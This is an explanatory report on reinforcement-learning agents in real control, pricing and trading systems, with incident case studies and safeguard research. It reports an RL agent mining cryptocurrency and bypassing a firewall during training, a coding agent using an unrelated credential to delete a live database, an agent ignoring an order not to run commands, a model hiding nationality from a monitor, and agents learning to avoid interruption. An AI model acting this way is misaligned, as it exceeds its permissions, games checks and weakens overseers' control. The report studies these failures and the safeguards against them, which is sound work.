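DeepMind's cooling system for Google's data centres had wider control over slower machinery. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded any settings that broke a safety constraint or whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It sent the best remaining settings to the data centre, where a local controller checked them again. Operators could take back control at any time, and the cooling would then run on written rules.

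Energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data. The operators had kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Savings were smaller in later tests at two other sites, where Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

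This is good evidence that a learning agent can control expensive equipment under strict limits, but weak evidence about markets, because the agent made only 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes, and buildings warm up slowly. An operator who needed two minutes to notice a bad setting could act before the next decision. The agent also had no opponent who could adapt to exploit it, as a rival trader or an intruder might.

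RL has also been used for congestion control, which requires much faster decisions. Computers sharing a network must each decide how quickly to send data. Sending too quickly causes queues and data loss, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, trained a neural network to set these rates. It was too slow for decisions that must take microseconds, so they converted it into decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests. This made each decision about 500 times faster with very little loss of quality. They then ran the converted policy on network cards in a working cluster, where it was the only method they tested that performed well on every benchmark.

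At that speed, safety has to come from testing the agent and keeping its task narrow. The agent can slow a network down but cannot disconnect a machine or delete a file. Copies of one policy on thousands of cards could still share a fault, much like the herding in the market simulations.

Companies announce launches more readily than retirements, so an announcement from 2018 or 2020 does not show that a system is still running. Most of the results also come from the organisations that built these agents. The descriptions are useful evidence of what engineers have managed to do safely, but they can't show how common such agents are or how often they go wrong.

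### Fuel prices in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), the best-known field study of pricing software, measured the software's effect on customers without help from the firms that used it. German fuel stations must report every price change to the competition authority, which makes the data public. The study used these data to examine what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

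The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how often a station adjusted its price, how large the adjustments were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. If at least two of these measures shifted at around the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. Many stations showed such shifts in mid-2017, which fits when the software spread.

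Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A manager might buy the software because local competition was already changing, and that change might be what raised margins. The researchers therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption. Headquarters may press all its stations to adopt the software for reasons that have little to do with local conditions at any one station.

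Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did, which would take a station from 8 cents a litre to a little over 10. The version published in 2024 extends the pattern to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

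Better demand forecasts or cost control would not easily explain this, because a station with no rivals should benefit from them too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and the researchers interpret the delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other. The simulated Q-learning sellers similarly moved from competitive prices to high ones.

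The study cannot show that the programs learned anything, however, because the researchers did not know which algorithm any station used. A simple hand-written rule that matched a rival's price cuts within minutes could have a similar effect, because the rival would gain almost nothing by cutting. Managers might also have taken a year to notice this and raise their prices. So the study is strong evidence that automated pricing can hurt customers when all competitors adopt it, but much weaker evidence about RL.

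Its method also depends on unusual data. Researchers could see each station's name, location and every price it charged. Public data from stock exchanges don't identify traders, so outsiders could not use the same method there.

### What the evidence leaves out

Secrecy probably causes the largest gap in the evidence. A trading strategy loses value when competitors copy it, so a firm with a very profitable RL agent has good reason to keep it secret. The deployments that firms do describe are often products, such as Aiden and Nasdaq's order type, which their owners need to advertise. Public examples may therefore be less risky than private ones. They may also make RL use seem more widespread than it is, since claiming to use AI helps sell a product.

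Surveys rely on firms to describe themselves. The Cambridge researchers warn that the person completing the questionnaire was likely to be whoever championed the AI project, and so had an incentive to report good results. Respondents may also understate how autonomous their systems are. A bank may tell its regulator that a person reviews each decision because that is its written policy, while in practice the reviewer approves everything within seconds. Only someone who watched the work or examined the logs could tell.

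Systems that worked are also more likely to appear in published results. Suppose 100 firms try an agent that makes no difference on average, but their results vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the 25 firms with the best results keep the agent and report on it, while the other 75 switch it off and report nothing, the average reported gain will be about 6%. Luck is unlikely to explain the savings at Google's data centres, which were large and sustained, but it could explain some of the small improvements that vendors advertise.

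Because few highly autonomous agents are in use, there is also little experience of how they fail. If two firms each ran one for a year, and each agent had a serious failure once a decade on average, the chance of seeing any serious failure would be only about 18%. A year without serious failures at the two firms in the UK survey would be almost no evidence that their agents were safe.

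## Incidents in which automated systems ran ahead of their operators

Most of what investigators know about fast failures comes from ordinary software. Two market accidents and one faulty security update show how much damage fast software can do without a learning agent. Incidents with RL-trained agents are newer and smaller, and most accounts of them come from people with a stake in how the incidents are explained.

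### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4% amid worries about European debt, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), focuses on one large order. A fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The order was for 75,000 contracts.

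The company sold the contracts using a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold the same number of contracts using people and several programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
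| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
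| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The program sold faster when volume rose, which makes sense if high volume means many people want to buy. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Because the program aimed to sell 9% of volume, this trading would have raised its sales target by about 2,400 contracts, although there was almost no new demand. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

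The automatic five-second pause came 13 and a half minutes after the program started and about four and a half minutes after the steep fall began. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change and cancel orders. Nobody stopped the fund company's program, which sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were rising.

Pauses had a different effect on individual shares. Many market makers' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check their data and their risks. Some staff feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market, and some that switched to manual trading couldn't keep up. With so few real offers left, some orders matched placeholder quotes that market makers had posted only to meet a duty to quote, and shares traded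 for a penny or for $100,000. A pause across a whole exchange stops buyers and sellers together, but when individual firms pause to protect themselves, those still trading have fewer offers to trade against.

The total cost is hard to calculate because most prices recovered. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed from the 2:40 price by at least 60%.

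Waddell & Reed disputed its role. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-Minis during the fall, that the market normally absorbs orders of that size, and that the price rose during its trade. The price did rise while the company sold contracts after the pause, but it fell by more than 5% while the company was selling the earlier ones.

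*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the market's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded the same way as on the three previous days. This fits the official report, which found that they worsened a fall they had not started. Trading as usual was not necessarily harmless, because a program that behaves normally can still amplify a fall when other buyers have left. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016.

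The fund company's program followed a written rule and had no planning horizon at all. It looked back one minute and never forward.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure inside a single firm. Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

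Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the function that made this code stop once an order was complete, and they didn't retest the code. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that still activated the old code on that server.

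At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the old function. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10.2 million a minute ($170,000 a second). These rates are only averages, because the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions when the orders stopped. Its router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second and lost about $115 on each, compared with $5 for the faulty agent in the earlier example of intervention time.

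Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one account at the open, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. The firm's monitoring tool also fell behind when volume was high. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old code then started running on those too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The order doesn't explain how they stopped the router.

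The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales (sales of shares it didn't own). If these positions had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If losses had also accrued steadily, an automatic stop at that point would have limited them to roughly $140,000.

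Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap in its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not broadly review whether it had enough controls against erroneous orders.

### The CrowdStrike update

A fault can also reach many machines at once. CrowdStrike released a routine update to its Windows security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made the software read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew it at 05:27. Computer Weekly reported in *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* that the update crashed more than eight million computers. That works out to over 100,000 computers for each minute the update was live.

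CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and customers needed more than ten days to undo the harm. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July, a level within normal weekly variation.

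Both a faster response and a slower release would have helped. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of its customers' computers and watched them for the same 78 minutes, about 80,000 would have crashed. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that installs one learned policy on thousands of machines.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

RL training was directly involved in an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the team that built the language-model agent ROME, describes how the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations early one morning. The traffic came from the servers where the team was training ROME. Some of it probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

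The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations came back at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They learned from the logs that the agent had, on its own initiative, used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

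This incident is good evidence that an agent in RL training can take harmful actions on real infrastructure, but why ROME did so is less clear. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of RL. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that ROME did not consciously choose to go rogue, and suggests that mining was a way to pursue a high score. The latter explanation is doubtful, because mining did nothing to complete the tasks and took computing power away from training.

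Acquiring resources also resembles the power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but mined coins would be of little use to an agent rewarded for finishing a programming task. The actions may instead have been rare experiments, since an agent in training tries many things that bring no reward. The researchers could test this by checking whether the behaviour became more common during training, and whether the model ever did it before RL.

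The team learned of the problem from the firewall rather than from its training measurements, and identified the cause only after the problem had recurred several times. The team mentions higher operating costs but gives no figure.

### Coding agents that damaged live systems

Other cases involve finished language models that companies use as tools. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

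The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it found that a login credential didn't match. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but 30 hours later he still didn't know whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping the businesses rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

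Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the company later recovered everything. Crane had written that every Railway credential of this kind gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the process for creating credentials had steered the user towards one with access to everything.

They agree that Railway carried out the agent's request immediately, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the same 48-hour window to deletion requests from software.

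Crane also published the agent's written "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible but false explanation.

Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug. Orders to the simulated network defenders in CAGE 4 also failed to take effect, though for a different reason.

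The cause of an outage at Amazon in the same month is more disputed. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a customer-facing system. A senior employee told the newspaper of at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without stepping in. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the December incident briefly interrupted one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

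The two explanations are partly compatible, because excessive permissions would explain how the tool could delete a live system, and the tool's decision would explain why it did. Amazon correctly argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands, but an engineer might have been much less likely to choose deletion as a fix.

In March 2026, Amazon also denied reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. Quinn (2026) argued in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company's rebuttals had become more defensive than informative.

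In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire upcoming season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

Developers now usually train such models partly with RL, but Crane, Railway and Amazon don't examine in their accounts whether that training made a destructive choice more likely. A model trained only on text could also pick the wrong command.

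### Whether ordinary failures are a guide to learning agents

None of these incidents is a known case of an RL agent causing a large loss in a market or network. Ordinary software caused Knight's $460 million loss and crashed the eight million computers. ROME took unauthorised actions during RL training, but its developers reported no large loss. The coding agents did limited damage, and nobody involved showed that RL was responsible. However, trading firms could have kept losses caused by RL agents secret.

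The Knight case shows that a firm can notice a fault within minutes and still fail to stop it for most of an hour. But case reports can't show how often such failures occur, because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if these came from a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera also sells products meant to prevent such damage.

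The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has an entry for the Kiro outage that includes Amazon's denial that AI was to blame.

Hindsight may also make Knight's 97 emails look like a clearer warning than they were. They were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that type. To judge how clear the warning was, one would need to know how many similar emails arrived on days when nothing went wrong. Most of these incidents also had several causes. Knight could have avoided its loss by checking the eighth server, deleting the old code or enforcing the $2 million limit, so calling any one of these omissions the cause is partly a matter of choice.

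Ordinary automation is still a good guide to how fast harm spreads, because an exchange processes an order the same way whether a written rule or a neural network produced it. The cases also show that automated systems can cause serious harm without planning over a long horizon.

These incidents are a poorer guide to how likely a learning agent is to fail, since it could be more or less likely to fail than the systems involved. The fund company's program ignored the price when it sold on 6 May 2010. An RL agent rewarded for getting a good price might have slowed its selling as buyers disappeared. But an agent rewarded only for staying close to 9% of volume would have learned to do much the same as the program, because its reward would be misspecified in the same way as the program's written rule.

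A fault in a learned policy could also be harder to undo than one in ordinary code. Knight's engineers made things worse by restoring an earlier version of their code. A learned policy may have no faulty line to find, and if engineers restored an older policy, it might not suit a market that had changed since that policy was trained.

Language-model agents differ most from older software in the range of things they can do. Knight's router could only send orders, although it could send millions of bad ones. The agent at PocketOS searched through files, found a credential meant for another purpose and used it on a system outside its task. An engineer could have protected Knight with a simple cap on orders or positions, but it is much harder to list in advance every harmful action available to an agent that can run arbitrary commands.

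## Tests of safeguards built into or around the agent

A working position limit could have stopped Knight Capital's order router in under a second. Engineers can specify in advance how large a position is too large, but many other harms are harder to define. Some safeguards change what an agent learns, others check its actions as it runs, and others identify when a person should decide. Researchers have tested most of them only on video games, simulated robots and small networks, so the results are better evidence of how each mechanism works and fails than of how well it would protect a bank.

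### Limits on average cost

Constrained RL scores an agent on a reward to maximise and a cost to keep down. The designer sets a budget, d, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per episode is at most d. An episode is one complete run, such as a trading day.

Many methods turn the budget into a price. They subtract λ points of reward for each unit of cost, and adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual rule, in which α is a step size and λ never falls below zero:

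λ ← λ + α (average cost − d)

Suppose the budget is 25, the average cost is 45, λ is 1 and α is 0.01. The multiplier λ rises to 1.2. An action that earns 5 points of reward and adds 4.5 units of cost was worth 0.5 overall and is now worth −0.4, so the agent learns to avoid it. Once the average cost drops below 25, λ falls and the agent takes more risks.

This rule is weak because it uses only the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. Similarly, a trading agent that loses $2 million on one day in 250 and nothing on the rest loses an average of $8,000 a day, which meets a limit of $10,000. Rarer disasters may not affect the average at all during training. If one happens every 1,000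 days on average, there is a 61% chance that 500 days of training contain none.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average penalty per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average penalty was 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit across all episodes, which is the constraint the method is meant to enforce. One algorithm met it, with an average penalty of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also scored only 2.9 on the task, compared with about 25 for the best three.

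Stricter constraints didn't help on this task. The researchers tried four other approaches, two of which responded directly to the episodes with the highest costs. As the penalties grew, the robots' scores fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Results were much better for running robots that had to obey a speed limit. One method kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run for three of the four robots, and in four of five runs for the other.

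Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often a policy can be safe and productive at once. A runner can slow down a little and still cover ground, but on a crowded course the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. This would be a problem for an agent that has to sell a large position in a falling market. It would also limit the benefit of methods that give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as the one Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam (2025) propose in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, because they can't create a safe alternative where none exists.

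### Checking every action

An agent that stays within its budget isn't guaranteed to be safe at each moment, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because the budget covers only the total for an episode. A run-time shield, a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect, is meant to provide that guarantee. In the version that *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the shield allows an action if all its possible results lie within a safe set, and otherwise substitutes one from a fallback controller.

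Every situation in the safe set must be acceptable and must also offer at least one action that keeps the system in the set, whatever else happens. A system that starts inside the set can then always stay there, because each safe action leads to a situation that has another. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

Suppose a trading agent may hold at most 1,000 shares. It holds 700, has an unfilled order to buy 250 more, and now proposes to buy another 100. The shield counts every order as filled, calculates a position of 1,050 and blocks the new order. The fallback is to send nothing, which is always safe here because the agent can't acquire shares it hasn't ordered.

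A limit in dollars is harder to guarantee. If the limit is $100,000 and the agent holds 1,000 shares at $100, a rise to $105 breaks the limit without the agent doing anything, so sending no orders is no longer a safe fallback. If the price can rise by at most 5% per step, the shield must cap the position at about $95,200, or 952 shares, to leave a margin. After a 5% rise, it must then sell 45 shares to restore the margin. If buyers want only 20, no available action keeps the guarantee. Bragg and Habli (2018) make a similar point in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, where they argue that RL systems in general need both a fail-safe state and a safe way to reach it. In the Flash Crash, selling became harder just when traders needed to sell.

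A shield can also allow every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose the agent repeatedly buys 100 shares and immediately sells them at a loss of one cent a share. It never holds more than 100 shares, so the 1,000-share limit never applies. At one order per millisecond, it completes 500 of these round trips a second and loses $500 a second, or $11.7 million in a trading day. A shield that also tracked the running loss would stop this. But it wouldn't stop the manipulation scheme described earlier, in which an agent buys gradually and sells in one block, because every order is permitted and the scheme makes money.

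Tests on simulated machines show that shields can keep them much closer to their targets. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared policies with and without a shield that could override them. Without it, one measure of how far the system strayed from its target rose from 2.95 to 5.81 for a cart balancing a pole, and from 2.33 to 6.99 for a four-rotor drone. In another test, which fixed the time between a pendulum's control updates, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps. When a shield intervenes that often, the fallback controller is controlling the machine most of the time, and there is little reason to have a learned policy.

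A shield can also be too cautious because its fallback policy is still learning. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) learns its fallback policy alongside the main one. Until the fallback becomes good at recovering from trouble, the shield blocks actions that a better fallback would have made safe. Waiting until the last moment to intervene can instead make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns.

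A simple check can be fast enough for a high-speed system. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the operations outside the neural networks took 0.013 to 0.053 microseconds per observation. More elaborate checks are much slower. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model to check whether a backup controller could return the system to safety within a set number of steps. When the researchers ran this check at every step, it took up most of the training time. Looking fewer steps ahead takes less computation but can make the shield more restrictive. The fastest trading systems are therefore better suited to simple caps on orders, positions and losses.

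A safety guarantee that holds only with some probability at each step weakens over a long run. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps a system in its safe set with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step. Even if ε is one in a billion, an agent that acts every millisecond could have a 2.3% chance of leaving the set in a trading day and a 99.7% chance in a year of 250 trading days. To keep the risk to 1% a year, ε would have to be about 1.7 in a trillion. Confirming a rate that low from observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of trading without a failure.

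Engineers can instead calculate ε from a model of the system, but the guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses the value of a separate check on actions when a planner and its model share an error. If the shield relied on the same market model as the agent, it would tend to approve the agent's mistakes. Engineers can detect changed conditions by tracking near misses, which are much more common than accidents. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simulated cars merging onto a motorway, by recording how close they come to other vehicles.

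### Shortening the horizon with MONA

Shields require someone to define the harm. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method that tries to avoid this requirement. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later exploit.

In ordinary RL, a later reward makes the earlier actions that led to it more likely. MONA cuts this link by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

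score for this step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

The agent optimises as if its discount factor, γ, were zero. It can still learn long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge each action without seeing its outcome. In the earlier example, the agent pays 1 point to push up a price and collects 1.5 points 100 steps later. Under MONA, the first step scores −1 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no good reason to overpay gives no approval, so the agent has no incentive to learn the plan, even if the overseer has never thought of manipulation.

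Farquhar and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which the researchers scored using the model's own tests. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

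The second experiment used made-up loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. With ordinary RL, it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewrite, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and a monitor meant to penalise any mention of nationality almost never penalised it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's score.

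In the third, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the published results for a neural-network version. The agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary RL and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon for a simpler agent and found that cheating became more likely as the horizon grew. Like Tran and Yu's comparison of discount factors, this is direct evidence that a longer horizon can cause harmful behaviour, although the grid was only four squares by four.

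The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. The researchers give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgement in the grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

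The method also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with learned ones. With the best of these, the agent did not cheat, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough either to cheat or to do what was intended.

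MONA's overseer works during training, which helps in a fast system because it doesn't have to keep up with the deployed agent. But it is hard to predict how useful one order among millions will be. Judging a minute of trading as a single step would be easier, but MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. It also can't fix problems that don't require foresight, such as the defender that kept restoring its server or the traders with γ = 0 that traded less aggressively than a cartel.

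### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

Operators who keep stopping a learning agent may teach it to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

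They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so a forced action doesn't reduce the value of the action before it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced. In one of the paper's examples, with γ = 0.5, the better course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if operators interrupt at least half the time. A worse course that avoids interruptions is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns that one, while Q-learning still learns the better course. Designers can fix Sarsa by replacing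 the forced action in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

This is a mathematical proof, and it relies on some strong assumptions. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which excludes settings where it could go bankrupt or permanently lose data. It must also keep trying every action in every situation forever, so the stop button has to fail occasionally, though less and less often. The proof allows, for example, a 1/log t chance of failure at step t. At that rate, an agent that acts every millisecond would ignore about 6% of presses after a full trading day. This would hardly matter if its supervisor held the button down, because the agent would probably obey a few milliseconds later. An agent that acts once a day would still ignore about 17% of presses after a year, and each failure would delay the stop by a day. Designers can scale these chances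 down, but the agent then explores less in the situations where people interrupt it.

Many current agents don't use Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in deep RL, aren't safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that interruptions create a further difficulty when several agents learn together, because they can change the joint behaviour the agents learn.

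Freezing the policy before deployment avoids the problem of learning from interruptions altogether. Neither approach gets anyone to the button sooner.

### Changing priorities without retraining

A network's operators may suddenly care more about one server than another, and retraining a defender takes time. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, combine a trained RL policy with a second policy that favours actions protecting chosen servers:

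chance of an action = (1 − w) × chance under the RL policy + w × chance under the protective policy

If the RL policy would restore a database server 10% of the time and the protective policy 60%, with a weight of w = 0.5 the agent would restore it 35% of the time. In the adaptive version, w is 1 while the agent observes an attack affecting a protected server, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested this in a modified version of the second CAGE Challenge. They compared it with the usual alternative, which adds a bonus to the training reward for protecting the servers. The table shows results when the aim was to keep all the protected servers available. Scores closer to zero are better, and the damage figure covers only the protected servers. Scores are comparable only within a column, because tests on the larger network ran for twice as many steps.

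| Defender | 16 machines: ordinary score | Damage | 46 machines: ordinary score | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| RL policy alone | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Bonus during training | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |
| Equal mix (w = 0.5) | −1,947 | 0.15 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Protective policy alone (w = 1) | −5,492 | 0.09 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
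| Adaptive | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |

The researchers left the protected servers out of the RL policy's reward, so the policy was bound to neglect them. The training bonus worked best on the small network but largely failed on the larger one, perhaps because its signal became too sparse for the agent to learn from. The adaptive method protected the servers just as well on the larger network as on the small one.

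But on the larger network, the adaptive defender had a worse ordinary score than a defender that only watched. The drop in score was much smaller when the aim was confidentiality, which involves fewer servers: the adaptive defender scored −3,264, about 55% worse than the RL policy alone. The study's claim that its method preserves core defensive performance therefore holds for only some priorities.

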